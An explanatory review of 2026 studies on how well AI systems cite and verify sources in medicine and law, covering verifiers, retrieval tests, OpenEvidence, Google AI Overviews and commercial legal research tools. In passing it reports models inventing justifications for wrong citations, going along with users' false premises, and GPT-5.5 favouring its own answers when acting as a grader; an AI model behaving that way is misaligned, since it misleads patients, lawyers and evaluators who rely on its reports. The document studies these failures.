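In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations to scientific papers. Researchers had created many of the errors by distorting correct citations. The models had the most trouble with errors of meaning, such as presenting a finding about Twitter as one about all social media. A medical equivalent would be applying the results of a trial in healthy adults to patients with kidney disease. Letting the models reason at length before answering raised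 their average score for naming the type of error by 13.0 points, but raised their score for deciding whether a citation was wrong by only 1.4 points.

If the search returns poor evidence, even a good verifier can judge claims less accurately than it would with no evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 63 claims three times. The model judged 87.3% correctly with the right evidence, 81.0% with no evidence, and only 38.1% with evidence from a simple keyword search. The sample is small, and on 55 claims about the climate the drop was much smaller, from 70.9% to 60.0%.

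### MedRAGChecker adds a database of medical facts

Entailment doesn't reliably show that a claim is safe when the retrieved passages leave out a crucial fact. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". The text verifier gave a probability of 0.93 that the passages entailed this claim, because the passages didn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness linked to aspirin in children. The researchers therefore added a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between pairs of items, such as a drug and a condition it can cause. The graph gave the claim a score of 0.05.

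The system combines the two scores only if the text verifier's is above 0.7 and the graph's is below 0.3. Otherwise it uses the text verifier alone. The formula for combining them is

logit(P) = β × logit(p) + (1 − β) × logit(s)

Here p is the text verifier's probability, s is the graph's score, P is the combined probability, and β sets the weight of the text verifier's probability. The logit of x is ln(x / (1 − x)), which is positive when x is above 0.5 and negative when x is below it. For aspirin, the logit of p is 2.59 and the logit of s is −2.94. The paper gives a combined probability of 0.18, so the system rejects the claim. This result corresponds to a β of about 0.26.

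Ji and colleagues tested the method on answers that three small medical models wrote to questions from four datasets. They compared the text verifier alone with versions that used one of two graphs, DRKG or BioPortal. DRKG covered 62.7% of the pairs of items mentioned in the claims, and BioPortal covered 94.2%. For Meditron3-8B's answers, the system labelled 14.6% of claims as contradicted with text alone, 27.3% with DRKG and 13.5% with BioPortal. The researchers attribute the increase to gaps in DRKG, the smaller graph. In one case, the system rejected a true claim about ibuprofen's effects on the stomach because the graph it used had no entry linking the drug to those effects.

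Ji and colleagues give average contradiction rates of 29.2% for text alone, 34.2% with DRKG and 25.2% with BioPortal, but their results for the three models average 19.9%, 21.1% and 15.0%. The ranking is the same in both sets. They also report that, where adding the graph changed the verdict, human annotators agreed with the combined system 69.8% of the time and with the text verifier 63.4% of the time. Those figures can't both describe such claims, because they add up to more than 100% and an annotator can agree with at most one of two opposite verdicts. The result favours the graph, but it isn't clear by how much.

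The comparison of MedRAGChecker with two general-purpose checkers, RAGAS and RAGChecker, also doesn't show which is most accurate. On one set of consumer health questions, MedRAGChecker rated the answers 82.5% faithful, RAGAS 74.9% and RAGChecker 70.8%. All three rated the same answers, so the highest score shows only that MedRAGChecker accepted the most claims. MedRAGChecker's text verifier was also weak at recognising contradictions, which could harm a patient if missed. Its F₁ score for contradictions was 41.3% when the researchers compared its labels with those of GPT-4.1. F₁ combines recall, the share of errors a checker finds, with precision, the share of its flags that are right.

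### GANDR drafts with one agent and audits with another

When a model reviews its own draft, it may simply repeat the reasoning that led to a mistake. In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by splitting the work between two agents. One drafts a legal answer in a fixed order (conclusion, rule, explanation, application, conclusion) and cites a retrieved passage for each claim. The other receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the drafter's reasoning, and labels each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. Both agents run on the same model, so they may still make the same mistakes.

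The researchers compared GANDR with five other systems on 185 legal questions. A language model judged whether each answer reached the right conclusion. A stricter score also required each answer to include at least one citation and to cite only passages that the system had retrieved.

| System | Right conclusion | Right conclusion and traceable citations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57.3% | 38.4% |
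| Structured prompt with self-check | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Improved retrieval | 60.5% | 43.2% |
| Researcher and writer agents | 58.4% | 21.6% |
| Self-correcting agent | 51.4% | 21.6% |
| GANDR | 71.9% | 70.8% |

GANDR beat the best baseline by 11.3 points, but the audit didn't cause that lead. A simple program releases a draft if it has the right sections and citation format, regardless of the auditor's verdict. It released 98.6% of drafts at the first attempt. In an earlier design, a draft had to pass the claim-by-claim check before release. That triggered rewrites of almost every answer, and strict accuracy fell to 48.1%. Qian and colleagues attribute the lead to the drafting set-up and the release rule, and say that leaving the self-check out of the prompt may also have helped. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the lead shrank to 3.2 points.

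The strict score doesn't measure whether a cited passage supports its claim, so the researchers tested the audit separately. Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims. On the 131 where they agreed with each other, 80% of the auditor's flags were right, and it caught 88% of the claims that needed attention. It was much worse at identifying the problem, matching the annotators' exact label only 46% of the time. The sample contained equal numbers of each of the auditor's four labels, so three quarters of the claims had been flagged. In ordinary use, most claims would probably pass, so missed claims would make up a larger share of those needing attention and the catch rate would be lower. Even so, the auditor seems better suited to flagging doubtful claims for a lawyer than to ordering rewrites.

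### Planted errors in legal briefs

*Who Checks the Citations?* tests whether AI can find citation errors in text someone else wrote. Of its 1,300 excerpts, 1,000 come from briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of those 1,000 excerpts. The other 300 are the model-written case summaries described above.

Five models worked as agents on 390 of the excerpts. They could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and kept a running list of which citations they had confirmed. GPT-5 did best of the five, with a recall of 84.4% and an F₁ of 55.0%. Without the tools, its recall was 58.2%. The recall and F₁ together determine the precision:

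precision = F₁ × recall / (2 × recall − F₁) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.408

The paper's own figure is also 40.8%, so about six in ten of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. The share of false alarms would probably be higher for ordinary filings, because most contain fewer errors than these excerpts. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Opus 4.8. It found fewer errors than GPT-5 but raised far fewer false alarms, which gave it an F₁ of 68.8%.

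| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent cases found | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case names found | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotations found | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holdings found | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page numbers found | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors found (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% |

Claude's 3.6% for page numbers is roughly consistent with its overall recall, even though it looks like a misprint. Page numbers are difficult partly because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which often appear only in Westlaw and LexisNexis.

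GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, even though half of the excerpts contained no more than two citations. It hit the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, and running out of steps caused more than a third of the misses the researchers analysed. It often wasted steps repeating searches that had already failed. Real briefs are much longer than these excerpts, and the longest one the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations.

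Although the researchers hadn't planned this use, the agent found more than ten mistakes that the briefs' human authors had made, such as writing "587 U.S. 460" instead of "567 U.S. 460".

### Right case, wrong page

Better access to page numbers would not solve the whole problem. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma gave fourteen model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether the page supported the lawyer's or judge's point. Some citations were genuine, while in others Verma had substituted an unrelated case or changed only the page number.

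The models caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in citations from court opinions and 52–83% in citations from briefs. GPT-5 caught 77.0% of the wrong pages in briefs, compared with 52.8% in the test where it had to find the page itself. The two tests used different briefs and methods, but the gap suggests that access to the page matters and that reading it carefully is a separate problem.

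In Verma's example, a court had cited page 364 of a securities case involving Donald Trump's casinos for the rule that a statement must be read in context. Verma changed the page number to 371, a page that describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something it doesn't contain. About two thirds of its misses came with an invented justification like this, which could easily convince a lawyer who didn't check the page.

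When GPT-5 missed a wrong page for a citation that included a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92% of the time. Ordinary text search could catch many of these errors without a language model. Verma instead told the models to look for the quoted words and to reject pages that merely covered the same topic. These are the results for four of the configurations on court opinions:

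| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Valid citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 11.2% | 66.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

Every model caught more errors but also flagged more valid citations. Some apparent misses may be fair judgements, because a neighbouring page sometimes supports the same point. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time.

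### Real sources that the database lacks

A verifier that looks up sources in a database can't tell an invented source from one that the database lacks. The test with planted errors included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations by other means, such as finding another opinion that cited the same case. Free citation look-up tools have the same limitation.

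Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, measured how much the database can distort a hallucination rate. Four commercial models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law. A program extracted the statutes they cited and looked for each one in a database of citations from Ukrainian court decisions:

citation grounding = cited statutes found in the database / all cited statutes

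When checked against an early version of the database, built from about 467,000 citation records, 15–21% of the models' citations seemed to be invented. Ten weeks later, the database held 331 million records, and the figure for the same answers fell to 0.1–1.1%. The early version had rejected all six articles in the Customs Code's chapter on customs offences.

To confirm that size explained the change, Ovcharov simulated smaller databases by drawing records at random from the large one. If each record has a probability p of being kept, a statute that courts have cited k times appears in the smaller database with probability

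1 − (1 − p)^k

If the sample keeps one record in 700, roughly the ratio between the two versions, a statute with 1,000 citations has a 76% chance of appearing, but one with 10 citations has a 1.4% chance. A model that cites an obscure but relevant law is therefore more likely to look dishonest than one that cites only famous laws. The simulation reproduced the early scores to within 0.018 on average, using no information about the models except which statutes they had cited.

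The larger database produced more believable results, but the models' scores differed by only 0.010, too little to rank any two of them with 100 questions. Ovcharov had also tested his own company's chatbot, which searches the court records the database came from. It scored highest with both versions of the database, but he left it out of the comparison because the overlap gave it an advantage. A developer who checks a system against the collection it searches will have the same problem.

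Ovcharov then looked up the flagged citations in a separate register of legislation. The early database had flagged 54 different citations in the company chatbot's answers, and all 54 were real. The larger one flagged four citations by the other models. Two were invented, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193, and one was a real article that no court decision in the database had cited. He couldn't classify the fourth, Article 261 of the Labour Code. Its number is within the code's range, but the register has no text for it in any edition, so the article may have been repealed or the register may be incomplete.

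## What tests in medicine have found

The most direct way to test retrieval is to ask a model the same medical questions with and without documents. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, by a team based mainly at Yale, did this with 2,019 records of real dermatology consultations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, read each patient's notes and ranked the possible diagnoses. It put a diagnosis from the patient's record first 8.2 percentage points more often with documents than without. An improved retrieval system raised the gain to 10.5 points.

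The team also used 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks and 1,278 difficult cases published by the journal *JAMA*. The table shows how each model's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when it received documents.

| Model | Benchmarks, standard retrieval | Benchmarks, improved retrieval | *JAMA* cases, standard retrieval | *JAMA* cases, improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
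| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The standard system searches with the question as written and gives the model the top results. In the improved system, the model first answers without searching, and the system then searches with that answer and its reasoning instead of the question. A small model, trained on medical experts' judgements of relevance, discards passages that don't help. If it discards all of them, the main model answers without documents.

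Using a model's first answer to search for sources can help because the passages needed to settle a diagnosis may not resemble the question. But it can also reinforce a mistake. In one child's case, the model first suggested parvovirus, which steered the search towards that infection, and the system never found the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

Retrieval helped the weakest model most and hurt the strongest. It changed GPT-4o's benchmark scores too little to distinguish from chance, but standard retrieval clearly lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy. The researchers suggest that strong models already know most of what these collections contain, so good passages add little, and bad ones can still mislead them. Improved retrieval beat standard retrieval for all nine models tested on the benchmarks, but it did not beat answering from memory for the two best, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B.

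These results don't justify letting GPT-5.4 answer from memory about a drug warning issued last week. The benchmarks mostly test established knowledge, whereas retrieval is mainly useful for new guidelines, hospital protocols and patients' own records. The team also tested only systems that search once for every question, not agents that search in rounds or decide whether to search.

### Where standard retrieval loses information

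Before building the improved system, the team traced 200 questions through the standard one, half from patients and half in the style of US medical licensing exams. For each question, the researchers had a list of facts that an adequate answer must include. Eighteen medical students and doctors made 80,482 judgements about the passages, the citations and the answers that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B wrote.

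The retriever supplied 16 passages per question. Only 21.8% of them contained any of the required facts, and none did for 31% of questions. The models then cited many of the wrong passages.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Required facts found in the retrieved passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Required facts found in the passages the model cited | 30.6% | 22.1% |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
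| Answers with no factual error, without documents | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers with no factual error, with documents | 62.0% | 38.5% |

With standard retrieval, GPT-4o gave 12 fewer error-free answers out of 200. The share of its statements that were factual fell by only 1.6 percentage points, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual. The test is therefore stronger evidence that standard retrieval failed to help than that it did great harm.

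In some of the errors, the model used sources that did not address the question. GPT-4o told one user that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study of how the body processes the drug. The study had used that dose but did not examine whether it was safe. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama received passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and used some of them in its answer.

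Documents also seem to have caused the models to drop facts that they would otherwise have given from memory. When the retriever missed the evidence for a required fact, Llama covered that fact 39.4% of the time, down from 46.7% with no documents, and GPT-4o covered it 56.4% of the time, down from 58.1%.

Coverage rose when a model had retrieved and cited evidence for a fact. For GPT-4o, it rose from 63.7% to 66.8%. This comparison is partly circular, because a model that mentions a fact is more likely to cite a passage for it.

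Newer search tools may find better material. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026), experts judged 90% of the cardiology articles found by ChatGPT-5 to be relevant, compared with 20% of those found by another tool, Scite. But the 90% and the 21.8% measure different things, because an article can be relevant to a research topic without containing the fact a particular patient needs.

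### SourceCheckup: do the cited pages support the answer?

The Yale-led team judged whether cited passages contained required facts, but not whether they supported the statements that cited them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested for that support in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, using a system called SourceCheckup. They put 800 medical questions to seven models and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

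Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an earlier version, which wrote questions based on Mayo Clinic pages for patients, articles for doctors from the reference service UpToDate, and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. GPT-4 then checked each answer statement by statement. A statement passed if any source in the same answer supported it, even if the model had attached that source to a different statement. This is more lenient than checking only the nearest citation.

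GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other, which suggests it was a reasonable substitute for one doctor. But a consensus is easier to match than one person's opinion, because individual mistakes affect it less. In the published study, doctors' independent assessments also supported the automated results.

Depending on the model, 50–90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not support, and sometimes the sources contradicted it. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

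The earlier version of the study describes two cases in which GPT-4 with retrieval cited a real page on the right subject that did not support its claim. In one, the model recommended a starting shock of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. Its source discussed only biphasic machines, which send current both ways and need less of it. In the other, the model claimed that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but according to its source, the evidence did not support this.

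### From statements to whole answers

A rate per statement and a rate per answer can give very different impressions of the same system. If each statement has a probability u of lacking support, and the errors are independent, then an answer with n statements has at least one unsupported statement with probability

P = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

If errors are independent, u is 30% and an answer has five statements, P is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. For GPT-4o with web search, the measured P was nearly 50%. Independent errors would produce that figure only if answers had about two statements each, since 1 − 0.7² is 51%. Medical answers usually make more claims than that, so the errors must cluster, with many in some answers and none in others.

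If all the unsupported statements are in half of the answers, and answers are about equally long, then roughly 60% of the statements in those answers are unsupported. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

Some of the clustering probably comes from the questions. In the earlier version of the study, the sources cited by GPT-4 with retrieval fully supported about half of its answers overall, but only 30% of its answers to questions based on Reddit posts. These questions often have no clear answer and draw on several areas of medicine. They are also closer to what patients ask than questions derived from textbook articles are.

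Longer answers can also make a model look worse on the rate per answer, even if its individual statements are just as accurate. If each statement independently had a 10% chance of error, 41% of five-statement answers would contain at least one error, compared with 88% of twenty-statement answers.

### Citing from memory with GPT-4o and GPT-5

In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare answers by GPT-4o and GPT-5 to 40 medical questions. How much a model writes matters in this comparison. To check the answers, they built a small verifier that uses an article's title and abstract to score its support for a claim, from −2 for strong contradiction to +2 for strong support. They prompted the models directly and describe no search step, so the results appear to show how well the models cite from memory.

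The researchers asked for citations in seven formats and tried to match each citation to an article in PubMed. They counted a citation as fabricated if they found no match.

- In three styles common in medicine (NLM, AMA and Vancouver), 61–83% of citations matched an article.
- In APA and MLA, which are more common in other fields, 45–50% did.
- When the models gave PubMed's own identification numbers, every citation matched.
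- When they gave DOIs, the codes that publishers assign to articles, most were invalid.

The perfect result for PubMed numbers is misleading because PubMed numbers its articles in order, so almost any plausible number belongs to some article. The articles these numbers led to did not support the model's claims in 96.3% of cases for GPT-4o and 85.7% for GPT-5. For one claim about skin moisturisers, GPT-5 gave the number of an article about imaging in keyhole surgery.

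In the five written-out styles, about half of the matched articles did not support the claim for both models (42.8–55.8% for GPT-4o and 44.9–53.0% for GPT-5). But GPT-5 made 18.6–36.3 claims per answer, depending on the format, compared with 5.1–7.4 for GPT-4o and 10.3 for human experts. It therefore gave readers more supported claims than GPT-4o did, and also more unsupported ones.

The differences between formats may come partly from the method, because PubMed's matching tool may find references in some styles more easily than in others. A failed match also doesn't prove that an article doesn't exist. The verifier misses evidence that appears only in the body of an article. On the dataset that supplied the questions, it matched the human labels 74.8% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5 did.

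Jin and colleagues then ran the verifier on about 57,000 cited statements from clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. It flagged about 5% as contradicted by the cited article. Two people reviewed 100 of the flags and found that 32 were right. One guideline stated that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited found no lasting benefit. If the sample is typical, the sources contradict about 1.5% of the statements. This rate isn't comparable with the error rates for chatbots, which also count statements that a source doesn't address. Guidelines, like the papers with invented references, can therefore pass errors on to systems that quote them.

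### OpenEvidence and the general chatbots

US physicians send more than a million questions a day to OpenEvidence, a search-based assistant for doctors. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave it 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 references in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from prominent journals. By contrast, when Topaz and colleagues asked models released in 2026 to supply missing references without a search, about a third of the responses contained a fabricated one. The tasks were different, but the gap is so large that retrieval very probably explains much of it.

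The study did not test whether the references supported the answers, so its results can't be compared with SourceCheckup's 30%. The answers averaged 33 references each, and few doctors could check that many during a consultation.

Other evidence suggests that misreading remains a problem. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, reports that OpenEvidence made errors of interpretation even when its citations were accurate, and that it often reinforced doctors' decisions instead of changing them. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), clinicians compared research summaries written by specialists with summaries written by AI systems. The main weaknesses they found in the systems that used retrieval were misread studies, missing concepts and missing key references.

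*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, as it stood in June 2026, with three general models that could search the web, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from doctors who used OpenEvidence. 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them.

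The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons that a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. When the physicians compared OpenEvidence directly with GPT-5.5, they judged OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons, GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and the two equal in the rest. OpenEvidence's largest win difference was +38.8, for the quality of its sources.

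In the main analysis, though, the physicians saw the answers without citations, so they had to judge source quality from what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline. The results were similar for a second group who saw the citations. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed only slightly about which was easier to verify.

Answer length also affected the ratings. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, so its poor score may partly reflect brevity.

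OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, although independent researchers agreed on the plan and analysed the results. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and 1.2% of them completed the evaluation. On 187 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's public benchmark with marking criteria written by doctors, OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, but by a smaller margin of 14.1.

An earlier study found the opposite, with general models ahead of specialised tools. Feng and colleagues report that the earlier study took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system, and that 12 physicians at a single institution scored each answer separately. So each kind of tool did better on questions that doctors had typed into that kind of tool. Doctors may ask the two kinds of tool different questions, and both results could be right for their own users.

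Spichak (2026) reported in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that OpenEvidence's cofounder, Daniel Nadler, objected to the earlier study's use of public benchmarks because the general models may have been trained on the questions. UpToDate, whose AI tool was also in the study, complained that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the study. Neither objection shows that the specialised tools were better.

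Feng and colleagues also had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers. The models' rankings generally matched the physicians' on which system was best, but not on the order of the others. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the physicians'. These results are a reason for caution about automated grading of medical answers, though choosing the better of two answers leaves more room for bias than checking whether a page supports a statement.

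### Google's AI Overviews

Most patients don't have access to a tool for doctors, but many see an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported that some of these summaries put people at risk. One wrongly told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called "really dangerous". Another of the newspaper's examples gave false information about liver function tests. Nine days later, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported that Google had removed some of its health summaries.

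Google disputed the findings. According to Search Engine Journal, a spokesperson said many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that, from what the company could tell, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. Google also said the vast majority of AI Overviews were factual and helpful, and about as accurate as its older search features. The newspaper's examples show that dangerous errors occurred, but not how often.

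For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions from HealthBench into Google on 16–18 September 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 96.4% of them. The researchers used a classifier called HallOumi to check each cited statement against the pages it cited, leaving out statements whose evidence might have been on an unreadable page.

HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. The researchers also checked 100 statements by hand, and the results show that it was too strict. People judged 67 of them supported, and HallOumi accepted 51 of those, a sensitivity of 76.1%. It rejected 30 of the other 33, a specificity of 90.9%. A standard correction combines these rates:

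true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

An estimated 56.7% of the cited statements were supported by the pages they cited. The 95% confidence interval is wide (45.3–68.6%) because the hand-checked sample was small. One unsupported statement in an overview was that a parent should keep a child awake after a bump on the head. None of the cited pages contained this advice.

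Another 4,996 factual statements, about a fifth of all statements in the overviews, had no citation. If those count as unsupported, citation recall was about 40%, excluding statements for which some pages were unreadable.

The overviews cited nothing for 17.6% of the questions that the researchers classed as high-risk and 6.4% of those classed as low-risk, though the difference was smaller among short questions. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found no citations in 7.1% of AI Overviews, 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers and 0.3% of Perplexity's.

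The overviews also cited only 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary Google results. Compared with those results, a larger share of their citations went to commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and a smaller share to health services and academic hospitals. The cited pages scored lower than the ordinary results on four of six measures of credibility, but the differences were small.

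To judge the answers themselves, Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark them against the doctors' criteria. An answer gains points for content it should include, such as a statement that antibiotics don't treat viruses, and loses points for harmful content, such as advice to double a dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing one. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Most of the accuracy points they lost were for missing content rather than false statements. The doctors had written the criteria with longer chatbot answers in mind, which probably lowered the overviews' scores.

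For 2,065 of the overviews, the doctors' criteria included a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one such claim. This rate covers only questions where doctors had foreseen a particular mistake, and the questions were longer than typical searches, so it is not the error rate for health searches in general. When questions called for emergency care, the overviews recommended it with the right urgency 94.9% of the time.

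*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were judged "highly problematic". *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) cautions that an audit of five chatbots, apparently the same test, used questions designed to provoke mistakes, so its results may not apply to ordinary use.

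Overviews whose citations supported more of their statements were no more accurate or complete (the correlation was 0.01), and overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. But in the test of standard retrieval, Llama's statements were factual 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the stronger model, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%.

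There may be no link in Google's case because Gemini, the model behind the overviews, answers mostly from memory and finds pages to cite afterwards. Another possible explanation is that the pages are out of date or contradict the doctors who wrote the criteria. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to put the same questions to Gemini without search, which Agnoli and colleagues did not do.

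## What tests in law have found

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024, both launched tools that retrieve legal documents and write answers from them. The companies promoted retrieval as a remedy for hallucination but published no test results. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools on 202 questions, which they had registered in advance so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

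- Lexis+ AI searches LexisNexis's cases, statutes, rules and commentary.
- Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, searches Westlaw's cases, statutes, regulations and editors' notes.
- Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only articles about legal practice by the company's own lawyers.

For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents. They instructed it to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". These instructions made its answers easier to compare with the others, but probably also made it less likely to answer "I don't know".

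| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four factors in deciding whether a use of copyrighted work is fair? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can private citizens sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in the Eighth Circuit, one of the federal appeals regions? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case in which absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels counts as theft. |
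| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

The researchers scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and cited valid, relevant authority for its key claims. They counted it as incomplete if it was a refusal, missed the point of the question or left a key claim without a citation. They counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement, even a trivial one, or was misgrounded.

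A fourth scorer, who had not seen the original labels, scored 48 of the answers again and agreed with 85.4% of them. Two people will agree on some answers by luck, so the researchers also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The scorers agreed on 85.4% of the answers, so they disagreed on about one in seven. Their kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.77, which is good for legal judgements. These two figures imply chance agreement of about 36.5%, since (0.854 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.77.

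### How often the tools were wrong

The last column below leaves out incomplete answers. It and the breakdown by question group come from the paper's counts.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
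| GPT-4 without documents | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI made few errors mainly because it gave few complete answers. When it or Westlaw's tool did give a complete answer, that answer was about as likely to contain a hallucination as one from GPT-4, which answered without looking up sources. Of the three legal tools, only Lexis+ AI gave answers that were clearly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

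| Hallucinated answers by group | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Specific to a place or time | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Factual recall | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

Retrieval helped most with arbitrary facts. When asked who wrote the majority opinion in ten randomly chosen cases, GPT-4 hallucinated nine times. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw never hallucinated, but Lexis+ AI gave no complete answer to seven of the questions, and Westlaw gave none to nine.

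On 20 questions about well-established legal rules, however, Westlaw's tool hallucinated nine times, GPT-4 once and Lexis+ AI never. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, so adding documents may have made the model worse at questions it could already answer, as with GPT-5.4 on the medical benchmarks. Twenty questions are too few to be sure.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to be wrong. If every word carried the same risk of error in both tools, Lexis+ AI's error rate of 21% at 219 words would rise to 1 − 0.79^(350/219), or about 31%, at 350 words. Westlaw's actual rate was 44%, so length might explain a little under half of the gap.

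### What went wrong inside the tools

All three tools list the documents they retrieved. Magesh and colleagues compared these documents with the answers and inferred the likely causes of most hallucinations, though they couldn't see which parts of a document the model had received. An answer can have more than one cause of error, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
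|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

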